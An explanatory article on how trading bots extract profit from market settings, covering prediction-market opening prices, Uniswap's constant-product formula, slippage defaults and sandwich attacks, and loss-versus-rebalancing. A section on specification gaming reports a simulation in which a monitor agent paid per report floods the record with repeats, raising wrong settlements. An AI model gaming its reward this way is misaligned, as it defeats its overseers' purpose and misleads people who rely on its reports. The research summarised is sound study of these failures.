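# How automated agents profit from default settings, opening prices and subsidies in markets

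## Market rules, their default settings and the programs that trade on them

Many markets use numbers that someone chose before the first trade. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the operator opens every contract at 50 cents to avoid estimating each event's probability, and one contract concerns an event that people who follow the news think is 90 percent likely. The first trader to notice can buy contracts worth about 90 cents for 50 cents. Those purchases push the price up, leaving little profit for the second trader to notice. Whoever backed the opening price has in effect paid up to 40 cents a contract for information that was already public.

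The 50 cents is a default setting, a value that a market's designer fixes in advance and that applies unless somebody changes it. The length of an auction and the reward a platform pays to people who post offers can also be default settings. Automated agents, meaning programs that trade or bid without a person approving each action, are well suited to finding wrong settings because running a search costs almost nothing. Extraction is the profit they take from a market's rules or settings at the expense of the designer, other users or the people who supply the market with funds.

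### Why markets need settings at all

Economists use the word mechanism for a set of rules that turns what people do (bid, offer, vote) into an outcome (who gets what, and at what price). Auctions and systems for assigning children to schools are both mechanisms. Mechanism design is the study of which rules would produce a desired outcome, given that participants know things the designer does not and will act in their own interest. Leonid Hurwicz began the theory, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson refined and applied it. The questions in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on their work include which trading mechanisms realize the largest gains from trade, and which insurance schemes give the best coverage "without inviting misuse".

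After settling on the rules, a designer still has to fill in numbers. Some of these are defaults in the everyday sense, which exist because most people will not choose. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites the standard example, a 2001 study of US retirement plans by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. Automatic enrollment raised participation among new hires from 49 to 86 percent, though employees could still opt in or out as before. In effect, the default determined whether more than a third of them participated.

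A market in which a program quotes prices needs an opening price before any trader arrives, whereas in trade between people the price develops from somebody's first offer. The program's opening price is in effect a forecast, even if nobody believes it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, observe that prediction markets attract little trading except on prominent questions, because traders go where attention already is. An operator who wants a price on an obscure question can subsidize trading on it. The best-known method is the logarithmic market scoring rule, Robin Hanson's formula for an automated prediction market whose sponsor always offers to trade and can lose no more than a fixed amount. The sponsor expects to lose some of that money, since it pays for information from the traders who correct the price. It is hard to write the rule so that the money reaches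 only people who bring information.

Designers chose such numbers with human participants in mind. Chen and colleagues write that market design developed around people whose attention is scarce and for whom strategizing takes effort. If a setting lets a trader collect an extra 20 cents on each trade, no sensible person will spend a minute doing so, and the designer never hears about it. Under the same setting, a program that checks every trade for a fraction of a cent each collects 200,000 dollars from a million trades.

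Unequal sophistication caused problems in markets before bots existed. School districts adopted assignment systems in which families do best by ranking schools honestly, partly to protect sincere families from those who had learned to game the older systems. Programs add scale and speed, and competition among them does not always eliminate the profits. Chen and colleagues cite work by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim on stock exchanges, where the prices of closely related assets diverge for a few milliseconds at a time. Competition made traders faster at profiting from these gaps but did not end the profits.

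### An automated market maker, worked through

Several of the best-measured cases of extraction come from automated market makers (AMMs), whose arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. An AMM is a program that always offers to trade, at a price set by a formula and its current holdings. An ordinary exchange instead keeps an order book, a list of everyone's outstanding offers to buy and sell. Storing and matching such a list is expensive on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, because users pay for all storage and computation. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (Angeris, Kao and colleagues, 2019) describes the AMM design that Uniswap, an exchange on the Ethereum blockchain, made popular as an alternative.

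Uniswap's original formula is the constant-product rule. The program holds a pool of two assets, in amounts *x* and *y*, and accepts any trade that leaves their product where it was:

*x* × *y* = *k*

The quoted price of the first asset is the ratio *y*/*x*. If a pool holds 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 200,000 dollars, the quoted price is 200,000/100, or 2,000 dollars, and *k* is 20 million. If a trader then buys 1 ether, the pool has 99 left, so its dollars must rise to 20,000,000/99, or about 202,020. The buyer pays about 2,020 dollars before fees, 1 percent more than the quote, and the next quote is about 2,041.

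Larger purchases have a higher average price because each unit bought raises the price of the next. Ten ether from the same pool would cost about 22,222 dollars, or 2,222 each. A pool ten times as deep would sell 1 ether for about 2,002 dollars. Other people's trades can also move the price between the quote and the purchase, so a trader sets a slippage tolerance, the most the price can worsen from the quote before the trade is cancelled.

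The 100 ether and 200,000 dollars belong to liquidity providers, who deposit assets in an AMM for others to trade against, usually in return for a share of the fees. Their first deposit sets the opening price, because the price is the ratio of the two amounts. The formula does not include the price of ether in other markets.

Arbitrageurs connect the pool's price to prices elsewhere. They buy where an asset is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which brings the two prices together. Suppose ether rises to 2,205 dollars on other exchanges while the pool's price is still 2,000. An arbitrageur pays 10,000 dollars into the pool and takes out about 4.76 ether, which leaves 95.24 ether and 210,000 dollars in the pool and raises its price to 2,205. The arbitrageur then sells the ether elsewhere for 10,500 dollars, making a profit of 500 dollars.

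That 500 dollars comes from the liquidity providers. Their pool is now worth 420,000 dollars, whereas the original 100 ether and 200,000 dollars would be worth 420,500 if they had held them. Losses to traders who act on a pool's out-of-date price are called loss-versus-rebalancing. Only the first arbitrageur profits, because the pool's price is already 2,205 dollars by the time a second one arrives.

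Fees reduce the arbitrage profit a little. *Arbitrage and the Stability of AMM Price Tracking* (Li, Dahmani and Cai, 2026) derives the range of outside prices within which no arbitrage is profitable. If *P* is the pool's price and η is the fraction of a trader's payment that counts toward the trade, arbitrage is profitable only when the outside price is below η*P* or above *P*/η. If the example pool keeps 0.3 percent of each payment, η is 0.997, and the outside price must be below 1,994 dollars or above about 2,006, before any cost of getting the transaction onto the blockchain. At an outside price of 2,205 dollars, the paper's formula for the best trade gives a profit of about 470 dollars instead of 500. A higher fee protects liquidity providers better, but it also lets the pool's price drift further from the outside price before anyone can profit by correcting it.

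Arbitrage also helps ordinary traders, who would have no use for a pool whose price nobody corrected, so not all of this is predation. Li and colleagues point out that much of decentralized finance (lending and trading run by programs on blockchains) rests on the premise that arbitrage pulls prices back. They prove a version of that premise, in which the gap between the two prices settles into a stable pattern instead of growing without limit. The result holds under some technical conditions on how outside prices move and one condition on trades, which reach a blockchain in batches called blocks. Whenever the gap is large, there must be at least some minimum chance that the next block's trades remove at least a minimum share of the part of the gap outside the unprofitable range. The 500 dollars is therefore extraction by the definition above and also payment for a service, though nobody negotiated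 the price and the service may or may not be worth that much.

The prediction market described at the start relies on the same mechanism. Galanis (2026) notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* that market scoring rules, which include Hanson's formula, are mathematically equivalent to a class of automated market makers (AMMs). A wrong opening price on a contract is therefore similar to a stale price in a pool, because in both cases a formula keeps offering a price that better-informed traders know is wrong.

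### Permitted profit, theft and gamed specifications

None of the trades described so far broke a rule. In the 50-cent example, the program worked as its designers intended, but they had given it a bad number. Extracting money through such settings is different from theft through software bugs, a large subject of its own, in which a thief uses an error in a pool's code to withdraw other people's deposits.

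The line between trading and attacking a market is not always clear, though. Some programs use the price in an AMM to value an asset, for example when deciding how much somebody may borrow against it. Angeris and colleagues show that the cost of pushing a pool's price away from the market price grows in proportion to the pool's reserves, and that small pushes are relatively cheap. They warn that a program too sensitive to small price changes could let an attacker with moderate resources profit. Every trade in such a scheme would obey the constant-product rule, but the lender who lost money would still call it an attack, though the trader might well call it trading. Regulators and courts also apply rules beyond the market's own, and can find manipulation in a bid that the auction software accepted.

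AI researchers call a closely related failure specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. When the objective is a training reward, the usual name is reward hacking. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward that a developer writes for an AI system to a contract between a principal and an agent. Neither can list every circumstance, so what the developer asked for will differ in some cases from what the developer wanted, which makes specification gaming hard to prevent.

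Chen and colleagues simulated a market in which a sponsor with a fixed budget supported prediction contracts on the release of datasets. Part of the budget paid a monitor, a simulated participant that gathers evidence used to settle the contracts. When the sponsor paid for each report, whether or not it contained new evidence, the monitor flooded the record with repeats of old reports. The number of contracts that settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world, with an increase in 34 of 40 worlds. The agents were stylized, not language models, and the simulation cannot show how large the effect would be in a real market.

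An arbitrage bot that games a market does what its owner wants, which is to make a profit. The faulty specification is the market designer's. In AI training, by contrast, the developer who wrote the faulty objective is usually also the one who wanted something else from the system. This distinction disappears when somebody trains an agent on its trading results, because, as Chen and colleagues argue, the market's payoff rule is then the reward from which the agent learns.

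### Simple bots and language-model agents

Most of the extraction that researchers have measured comes from simple bots, which follow instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand. They compare two prices, subtract the fees and trade if anything remains. "AI" is a poor description of most of the programs involved. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that the algorithms used for high-frequency trading on conventional exchanges are also far simpler than advanced AI, yet act faster than any person could. Simplicity is an advantage in this work because a bot that only has to evaluate *y*/*x* can do so for every pool, all day, at almost no cost.

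A language-model agent is an automated agent that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to make decisions. Its user can give it a general instruction in plain English, and it can read the news, form a plan and carry it out. Its behavior is also harder to predict from its instructions. In May 2026, the European Central Bank described experiments in which algorithms that learn by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like bank runs. Language models in the same environment were less prone to runs, but their behavior was more varied and less predictable. A finding about one kind of program is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a claim about extraction by "AI" is too vague to assess unless the kind is specified.

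Figures for automated trading as a whole do not show how much either kind extracts. The ECB puts algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60 to 70 percent of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets, but most of those trades may have nothing to do with badly chosen defaults.

Language-model agents reached ordinary investors in 2026. In May the American broker Robinhood let technically minded customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its app that customers can instruct in plain language, and reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Robinhood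 said in its announcement that the agents would be available "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents.

Robinhood wrote that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts misstated this as agents "transacting" that often. Looking up a share price could count as using a tool, so the number of trades may be far smaller.

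Prediction markets opened to AI trading agents in the same month, but more cautiously. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how the investing app Public connected its users to Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets. A user tells Public's AI what strategy to follow, and the AI turns the request into fixed rules. After the user approves the rules, they run as code, and the agent cannot trade outside them. It works much more like a simple bot written by a language model than like a model deciding each trade.

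By default, Robinhood's product requires customers to approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off. While it is on, the agent is not strictly automated. If the retirement plans are any guide, many customers will leave it on. It is unclear who is responsible for the trades when a customer switches it off. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like acting on a friend's.

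Language-model agents may also lose money this way. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites recent experiments in which they were more susceptible than people to how choices were presented. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents set to reason at length were markedly less likely to accept a default but more susceptible to hints about what other people had chosen. More reasoning usually costs more money, so an investor who economizes on it may end up with an agent that accepts default settings while trading against a bot built to profit from them.

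## Uniswap's default price tolerance and the bots that profited from it

Until March 2023, the Uniswap website suggested the same slippage tolerance, 0.5 percent, for every trade, regardless of size. Bots collected part of that half percent. Uniswap then switched to a default that its software computes for each trade, while Sushiswap, a near-copy of Uniswap, kept the fixed one. Comparing the two exchanges gives a fairly direct measure of how much the bots had gained from the old default.

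### Why traders need a tolerance, and how bots use it

After a trader submits a trade on Ethereum, it waits in a public queue, the mempool, until it gets into a block. A new block comes about every 12 seconds. The website converts the trader's tolerance into a minimum amount, and the exchange carries out the trade only if the pool can deliver at least that much. If a trader sells ether for a quoted 10,000 dollars with a tolerance of 0.5 percent, the trade either delivers at least about 9,950 dollars or fails.

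If the tolerance is very strict, trades fail for innocent reasons, such as another customer buying first. The trader still pays the network fee for the failed attempt and has to try again at the current price. Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) suggests that a trader might accept 1 percent or more when buying a new token whose pool holds only 50,000 dollars. It gives 0.05 percent as an example for a 100,000-dollar swap between two stablecoins (tokens meant to stay at one dollar) in a pool of over 10 million dollars.

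A loose tolerance exposes traders to sandwich attacks, because anyone can see the queue of pending trades. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives an example with a pool that holds 100 units each of tokens X and Y and charges a 0.3 percent fee. A trader offers 10 X with a tolerance of 1 percent and expects 9.066 Y. A bot sees the pending trade and buys 0.524 Y for 0.529 X ahead of it. That raises the price just enough for the trader to receive 8.975 Y, 1 percent less than expected. The trader's own purchase raises the price further, and the bot then sells its 0.524 Y for 0.635 X, a profit of 0.106 X.

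The tolerance limits a trader's loss to roughly the tolerance times the size of the trade. If the bot pushed the price any further, the trader's purchase would fail and the bot would have nothing to profit from. At 0.5 percent, a trader can lose at most about 50 dollars on a 10,000-dollar trade. The limit on a 100-dollar trade is about 50 cents, which would not cover the bot's network fees. Heimbach and Wattenhofer prove that the bot's profit cannot exceed the victim's loss. Some of the difference goes to the liquidity providers, who collect the pool's fee on both of the bot's trades.

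### Why no fixed tolerance suits every trade

Heimbach and Wattenhofer analyze the attack as a game between a trader and a bot. They give the bot every advantage: unlimited funds, control over the order of transactions in the block, and the lowest possible network fee. Even so, it must pay for two transactions, one on each side of the victim's. If *s* is the tolerance, *v* the value of the trade and *b* the network fee for one swap, an attack cannot make money when

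*s* × *v* < 2*b*

The highest safe tolerance falls as the trade grows. With a network fee of 4 dollars, a 10-dollar trade is safe at almost 80 percent, a 1,000-dollar trade at just under 0.8 percent and a 10,000-dollar trade only below 0.08 percent. At that fee, the old default of 0.5 percent was unsafe for trades of 1,600 dollars or more.

A tolerance can also be too strict, causing trades to fail. A failed trade costs part of a network fee, and the second attempt may meet a worse price. The failure rate depends on the pool, so the authors estimate it from price changes in the pool's previous 2,000 blocks. They use this estimate to calculate a lower limit on the tolerance, below which failures would be expected to cost more than a sandwich attack. Their algorithm sets the tolerance just under the attack threshold if that is above the lower limit, and at the lower limit otherwise.

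To test the algorithm, the researchers simulated trades of five sizes in each of 120,000 blocks from January 2021, in eight Uniswap pools. In the busiest pool, which traded ether against the stablecoin USDC, the fixed 0.5 percent tolerance left almost every trade of 10,000 dollars or more open to attack and none of 1,000 dollars or less. The algorithm removed all the attacks on 10,000-dollar trades. The number of failed trades rose from 253 to 6,814, but the average cost of attacks and failures together fell from about 51 dollars a trade to 1.44 dollars. The algorithm helped less with 100,000-dollar trades, about 101,000 of which remained open to attack out of 120,000. In a quieter pool, fewer than 3 percent of trades of that size remained open to attack.

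The fixed default was reasonable for trades of about 1,000 dollars, where the algorithm barely improved on it in two of the pools. It was too low for smaller trades and too high for larger ones. The warnings on Uniswap's website were also misleading. The site warned users about bots if they chose a high but safe tolerance for a 10-dollar trade. When they chose a safe tolerance for a 10,000-dollar trade, it warned that the trade might fail and suggested raising the tolerance.

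The 51 dollars is a worst case because the simulation assumes that bots attack every trade they could profit from. Real bots miss some trades and face higher costs. Measuring real traders' losses from the default required data on the settings they used.

### What changed in March 2023

On 16 March 2023 Uniswap began to introduce a default tolerance equal to the network fee divided by the trade's value, kept between 0.1 and 5 percent. With a network fee of 10 dollars, the default is 1 percent for a 1,000-dollar trade and 0.1 percent for a 10,000-dollar trade. In both cases the trader risks about 10 dollars, which is less than the 20 dollars in fees the bot would have to pay. The 0.1 percent floor weakens this protection for large trades, because a 100,000-dollar trade has 100 dollars at risk, well above the bot's 20 dollars in fees.

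In *The Power of Default*, Chemaya, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using all of the roughly 5 million trades on Uniswap and Sushiswap that month. A transaction on Ethereum contains the minimum amount that the trader will accept but not the tolerance that produced it. The researchers ran their own computer on the Ethereum network, recorded when each trade entered the queue, and used the state of the pool at that moment to calculate what the website would have quoted. They then compared the quote with the minimum to get the tolerance. They could do this for 1,187,141 swaps on Uniswap and 19,111 on Sushiswap, after leaving out trades that passed through several pools and tokens that charge a tax on transfers. The estimates contain some error, since 2.6 percent of the Uniswap tolerances came out negative, which is impossible.

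Before the change, 24 percent of Uniswap swaps used the default tolerance of 0.5 percent. On Sushiswap the share was 67 percent. Many other Uniswap traders chose round numbers, and about 14 percent of swaps had a tolerance of 5 or 10 percent, far looser than the default. After the change, only 4.7 percent of Uniswap swaps used 0.5 percent, while the share at 0.1 percent, the new floor, rose from 2.1 to 11 percent. So most of the swaps at 0.5 percent had used that tolerance because it was the default, not because somebody preferred it. The researchers did not separate people from bots, so these figures cover all trades and don't measure human decisions alone.

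To find sandwich attacks, the researchers looked for two opposite trades in the same pool and block, from the same wallet or in matching amounts, with somebody else's trade between them. They compared losses only for widely held tokens and pools that traded every day, because prices for obscure tokens are unreliable. This subset covered less than half of all swaps, but traders in it still lost $16.6 million to 36,158 attacks in one month. The median loss was about $70 and the mean was $459.

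Attacks on Uniswap fell from 1,553 a day in the first half of March to 592 a day at the end of the month, and daily losses fell from about $878,000 to $164,000. But daily losses also fell by half on Sushiswap, where the default had not changed, so part of the decline had nothing to do with Uniswap's new default. Losses relative to trading volume are a better comparison, so the table converts the paper's figures to dollars lost per $10,000 swapped, including network fees for failed trades.

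| Exchange | Trades | Before the change | After the change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | All | 3.71 | 1.68 | 54.7% |
| Uniswap | Default kept | 13.66 | 1.37 | 90.0% |
| Sushiswap | All | 8.16 | 7.06 | 13.5% |
| Sushiswap | Default kept | 13.69 | 13.02 | 4.9% |

Traders who kept the default lost almost exactly the same on both exchanges before the change. Afterwards their losses nearly vanished on Uniswap and hardly moved on Sushiswap. That is strong evidence that the setting mattered, much stronger than the overall figure of 54.7 percent. If Uniswap's losses would have fallen by 13.5 percent anyway, as Sushiswap's did, the new default accounts for a fall of about 48 percent. (The paper's text gives Sushiswap's overall fall as 4.9 percent, but its table has that number only for trades that kept the default.)

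The old default also cost its users nearly four times the Uniswap average. Chemaya and colleagues suggest that attackers may have targeted people who kept it. Another possible explanation is that the average includes trades by bots and other programs that deal with the pools directly, which may be harder to sandwich than trades made through the website.

The stricter default did not cause enough failed trades to cancel out its benefit to traders. Across both exchanges, traders lost about 79,000 dollars that month in network fees on trades that failed because of the tolerance, roughly 0.5 percent of the losses to attacks. Because 81 percent of successful Uniswap trades had met no unexpected price movement, the researchers think even the 0.1 percent floor may be too loose. However, the 79,000 dollars leaves out the cost of retrying at a worse price, which Heimbach and Wattenhofer do count.

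The 90 percent figure comes from a small sample, 20,477 Uniswap trades before and after the change. Identifying the trades that kept the new default also took some guesswork. The researchers had to reconstruct what the website would have suggested and accept anything within 20 percent of it. The traders who kept the default in late March may have differed from those who kept it earlier. The data also end less than two weeks after Uniswap fully adopted the new default, which left the bots little time to adapt. These limits seem unlikely to explain a tenfold fall that did not occur on the other exchange, but the data don't show how long the improvement lasted.

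### Private transaction relays

A trader can also keep a trade out of the public queue by sending it through a private transaction relay, which passes it directly to block builders, the companies that assemble transactions into blocks on Ethereum. A bot that can't see the pending trade could only guess when to place its own trades around it, so the price tolerance matters much less.

Private relays at first seemed to work almost perfectly. In *Don't Let MEV Slip*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (2024) examined 534,198 trades made through Uniswap's website between January and August 2023. They found that private relays "effectively eliminate" the part of the price change that comes from hostile trading, but warned that this could change. Two of the four authors worked at Uniswap Labs, which runs the website, and a third had been a research fellow there.

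Users who route trades privately instead of through the open queue must trust the businesses that handle them. Builders see every private trade in full, and only their promise and their reputation keep them from trading ahead of it or passing it on. Some services also let bots bid for the right to trade immediately after the user, and return part of the proceeds to the user. Users of these services must trust both the operator and the bidders, who see some or all of the trade's details.

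Some traders move to private routes after being attacked. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) followed 36,205 Ethereum users after bots first sandwiched them in the public queue. Within 60 days, 37 percent had used a private route, and the share was 54 percent among users sandwiched for the seventh time. Some of them would have switched anyway, since private transactions rose from 32 percent of all Ethereum transactions in November 2024 to 50 percent in February 2025, and the study has no comparison group of users who escaped attack. Many of those who did not switch were trading again within hours, which Mancino and Rezzoli take as a sign that most victims never noticed.

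The protection has sometimes failed. Mancino and Rezzoli counted 2,932 sandwiches of private trades in November and December 2024, with losses of about 409,000 dollars, and one bot made nearly two-thirds of them. That count is probably too high. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, found substantially fewer, partly because gaps in the public records had made some ordinary trades look private. From July 2023 to June 2026, they identified 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum trades by seven bots, which they believe belong to one operator. The operator's profit after fees was about 255,000 dollars, which is small for this market. At least 63 percent of the victims' trades had passed through one of the auctions, although this does not prove that the auctions leaked them.

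Batch auctions, which settle many trades together, are another way to avoid the public queue. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) found negligible sandwiching on CoWSwap, which uses them, and more on services that send trades to the public queue.

### Sandwiches on Ethereum and Solana since 2023

Chemaya and colleagues cite an older estimate that sandwich attackers made over 100 million dollars a year in profit. It dates from when nearly all sandwich attacks happened on Ethereum and most trades were publicly visible before they were executed.

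Sandwich attacks continued after Uniswap changed its default. Heimbach and colleagues counted 1.79 million in Ethereum's public queue over the three years they studied, all after the change, with a median profit of around 10 dollars. One bot carried out more than half of them. A better default doesn't protect the many traders who type in 5 or 10 percent, or who trade through other websites. The daily count fell sharply from late 2024, about twenty months after the change. Over the whole period, the share of swaps that went through the public queue dropped from 60 percent to under 20 percent. The timing suggests that private routing contributed more to the decline than the new default did, but nobody has separated the two effects.

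Most of the profit from sandwich attacks is now made on Solana, a faster and cheaper blockchain. The same study found 28.0 million sandwiches there, by 8,631 bots, which kept 345 million dollars after fees. That is about 115 million dollars a year over the three years, close to the old Ethereum figure. The study does not estimate the victims' losses, which were presumably larger. The median attack on Solana grossed only 3.22 dollars. Low fees make such small attacks worthwhile and, by the logic of Heimbach and Wattenhofer's inequality, also reduce the tolerance that is safe.

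Solana has no built-in public queue of pending trades. It forwards each trade to the few validators (the operators who produce blocks) whose turn comes next, so users must trust those validators and the applications that submit their trades. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports an investigator's allegation that some validators sell early access to pending trades, from about $1,000 a month. In June 2024 the Solana Foundation withdrew its support from validators that it accused of helping attackers. Attacks still rose from about 28,000 a day to 46,000 over the following months, and settled near 20,000 only after others cut off more validators in 2025.

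By then the victims were concentrated among the users of a few trading applications. The largest group used Axiom, which marks trades with a request that nobody trade ahead of them. After the mark became available, 98.5 percent of the Axiom trades that bots sandwiched carried it. The request is binding on only one of the routes by which a trade can reach a validator, and most of the attacks showed no sign of using that route.

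Private queues have been more effective against sandwich attacks on other networks. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich bots on Arbitrum, a cheaper network that settles its accounts on Ethereum. They found 1,889 attacks on Base, a similar network, with a total profit of about $2,400. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded that most apparent sandwiches on such networks are not real attacks, and that the median one earns close to nothing.

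Every count of sandwiches depends on telling them apart from ordinary fast trading. Heimbach and colleagues include a bot only if sandwiches make up at least a quarter of its trades. If they had required a third, the total for Ethereum's public queue would have dropped from 1.79 million to 0.76 million, because the busiest bot would no longer qualify. Solana's total would have dropped proportionally less, from 28.0 million to 24.3 million.

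## Out-of-date prices in Uniswap pools

Bots that run sandwich attacks take money from traders, while another kind of bot takes it from liquidity providers, whose deposits make the trading possible. This second kind only has to detect that the price of ether has moved on another exchange, so it doesn't need a pending trade to exploit.

A Uniswap pool's quote changes only when somebody trades with the pool, which can happen only when a new block arrives. Ether's price moves many times a second on centralized exchanges such as Binance, where a company holds its customers' assets and matches their orders. Whoever trades with the pool first after a move therefore gets the old price. A professional trader on an ordinary exchange would cancel an offer when the price moved and post a new one. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) compares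 an automated market maker, such as a Uniswap pool, to a trader who never does this.

Suppose the outside price of ether rises from 2,000 to 2,200 dollars, and the earlier pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollars charges no fee. An arbitrageur buys ether from the pool until its price also reaches 2,200 dollars, paying 9,762 dollars for 4.65 ether worth 10,238. The arbitrageur gains 476 dollars at the liquidity providers' expense.

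The arbitrageur only has to know the current price and get a trade into the next block, without predicting anything. If ether then falls back to $2,000, the pool's quote is wrong again, and someone can profit by selling ether to the pool.

### Deriving loss-versus-rebalancing

Most of a liquidity provider's gains and losses have nothing to do with arbitrage. If the price of ether falls by a third, the provider's ether loses a third of its value, as anyone else's would. Milionis and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing the pool with an imaginary portfolio called the rebalancing benchmark. It starts with the same assets as the pool and always holds the same amount of ether as the pool, but makes every trade at the outside price. In the example, both sell 4.65 ether after the price rises, but the benchmark receives 10,238 dollars and the pool receives 9,762. Loss-versus-rebalancing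 (LVR) is the value of the benchmark minus the value of the pool.

To find how fast LVR accumulates, suppose that the outside price rises by a small amount, from *P* to *P* + Δ*P*. Arbitrageurs buy Δ*x* ether from the pool until its quote catches up. The quote climbs from the old price to the new one during the purchase, so the pool receives about *P* + Δ*P*/2 for each ether. The benchmark sells the same amount at the full new price. The pool therefore falls behind by

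Δ*x* × Δ*P*/2

How much ether the pool sells depends on its formula. Let *x*(*P*) be the amount of ether in the pool when the price is *P*, and |*x*′(*P*)| the amount it sells per dollar of price rise. Then Δ*x* is |*x*′(*P*)| × Δ*P*, and the loss is |*x*′(*P*)| × (Δ*P*)²/2. The squared price change is positive in either direction, so the pool loses when the price falls as well as when it rises.

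The last step is to replace the squared price change with its average. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the percentage change in price over some unit of time, such as a day. If the price moves randomly and without jumps, the squared change averages σ²*P*² per unit of time, which gives a loss rate of

σ² × *P*² × |*x*′(*P*)|/2

Milionis and colleagues show that |*x*′(*P*)| is also the curvature of the graph of the pool's value against the price of ether, so LVR is proportional to volatility squared times this curvature.

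Under the constant-product rule, *x*(*P*) is √(*k*/*P*), and |*x*′(*P*)| works out to *x*/(2*P*). Substituting this gives a loss rate of σ² × *P* × *x*/4. Such a pool always has half its value in ether, so *P* × *x* is half the pool's value, *V*, and the loss rate is

σ² × *V*/8

At a daily volatility of 5 percent, σ² is 0.0025, and the pool loses about 0.031 percent of its value a day, or roughly 11 percent a year, before fees. The example pool, worth 400,000 dollars, would lose 125 dollars a day. If volatility doubled, it would lose 500 dollars a day.

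Liquidity providers need fees to make up for this. Khaldoun (2026), in *Fee Implied Volatility for Concentrated Liquidity*, calculates the volatility at which fee income offsets LVR. With a fee of 0.3 percent, the example pool breaks even at 5 percent volatility if people trade about 42,000 dollars a day in it, a little over a tenth of its value. If they trade half as much, the break-even volatility falls to about 3.5 percent.

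Uniswap v3 lets providers restrict their deposits to a range of prices. A narrower range lets each dollar support more trading, and so earn more in fees, while the price stays inside it. It also makes the deposit sell more ether for each dollar the price rises. Milionis and colleagues show that the rate of loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR) per dollar deposited grows without limit as the range narrows.

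### Impermanent loss

Liquidity providers more often talk about impermanent loss, the difference between the pool's value and what the original deposit would be worth if its owner had held it. It is called impermanent because it disappears if the price returns to its starting point. The table shows the fee-free example pool after ether rises to 2,200 dollars and then either falls back to 2,000 dollars or rises by another 10 percent. The benchmark trades once after each move.

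| Dollars | Ether at 2,200 | Back to 2,000 | On to 2,420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original deposit, held | 420,000 | 400,000 | 442,000 |
| Rebalancing benchmark | 420,000 | 400,931 | 440,976 |
| Pool | 419,524 | 400,000 | 440,000 |
| Impermanent loss | 476 | 0 | 2,000 |
| LVR | 476 | 931 | 976 |

When the price returns to 2,000 dollars, impermanent loss is zero, even though arbitrageurs made 476 dollars on the way up and 454 on the way down. The benchmark made a profit of 931 dollars by selling ether at 2,200 and buying it back at 2,000, while the pool made nothing from selling and buying the same amounts.

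When the price keeps rising, impermanent loss instead overstates what arbitrageurs have taken. It reaches 2,000 dollars, but they have taken only 976. The other 1,024 dollars comes from owning less ether as its price rose, a loss that anyone who sold some at 2,200 dollars would also have had.

Milionis and colleagues studied a Uniswap pool of ether and the stablecoin USDC from August 2021 to July 2022. Changes in the price of ether accounted for 99.991 percent of the variance in providers' returns, and fees and arbitrage losses accounted for the remaining 0.009 percent. A comparison with the original deposit still includes most of the variance from price changes, so it is a poor measure of how much the bots took.

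### Trading fees and block times

The derivation above assumes that arbitrageurs pay no fees and can trade at any moment. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, drop both assumptions. In their model, arbitrageurs pay the pool's fee and can act only when a block arrives. If *f* is the fee and Δ*t* the average time between blocks, the share of blocks that contain a profitable arbitrage is

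1/(1 + *f*/(σ√(Δ*t*/2)))

The expression σ√(Δ*t*/2) is a typical price change over half the time between blocks. With 5 percent daily volatility and 12 seconds between blocks, it is about 0.042 percent. A 0.3 percent fee is seven times as large, so arbitrage is profitable in only about 12 percent of blocks.

When fees are small and block times are short, arbitrageurs' profit is approximately LVR multiplied by this share. Arbitrageurs pay the rest of the LVR back to the liquidity providers as fees. The table applies the paper's formulas to the 400,000-dollar pool. The last column gives the standard deviation of the gap between the pool's price and the outside price.

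| Fee | Blocks with a profitable arbitrage | Arbitrage profit per day | Typical price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80.7% | $101 | 0.06% |
| 0.05% | 45.6% | $57 | 0.07% |
| 0.30% | 12.3% | $15 | 0.20% |
| 1.00% | 4.0% | $5 | 0.60% |

A fee of 1 percent would nearly eliminate the arbitrageurs' profit, but it would also make the price gap much wider and drive ordinary traders to cheaper exchanges. No single fee stays right for long, because arbitrage profit grows with the cube of volatility when the fee is large compared with price changes between blocks. A fee that protects providers well in a calm week may protect them badly in a turbulent one. Uniswap's old half-percent tolerance had a similar weakness.

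The time between blocks is also a setting, chosen by the blockchain's designers rather than the exchange's. Without a fee, it barely affects the total loss. With a fee, the loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the block time, because shorter blocks give the price less time to leave the range where arbitrage is unprofitable. In the example, cutting the block time from 12 seconds to 1 would reduce the share of blocks with a profitable arbitrage from about 12 percent to about 4 percent, and arbitrageurs' daily profit from 15 dollars to about 5.

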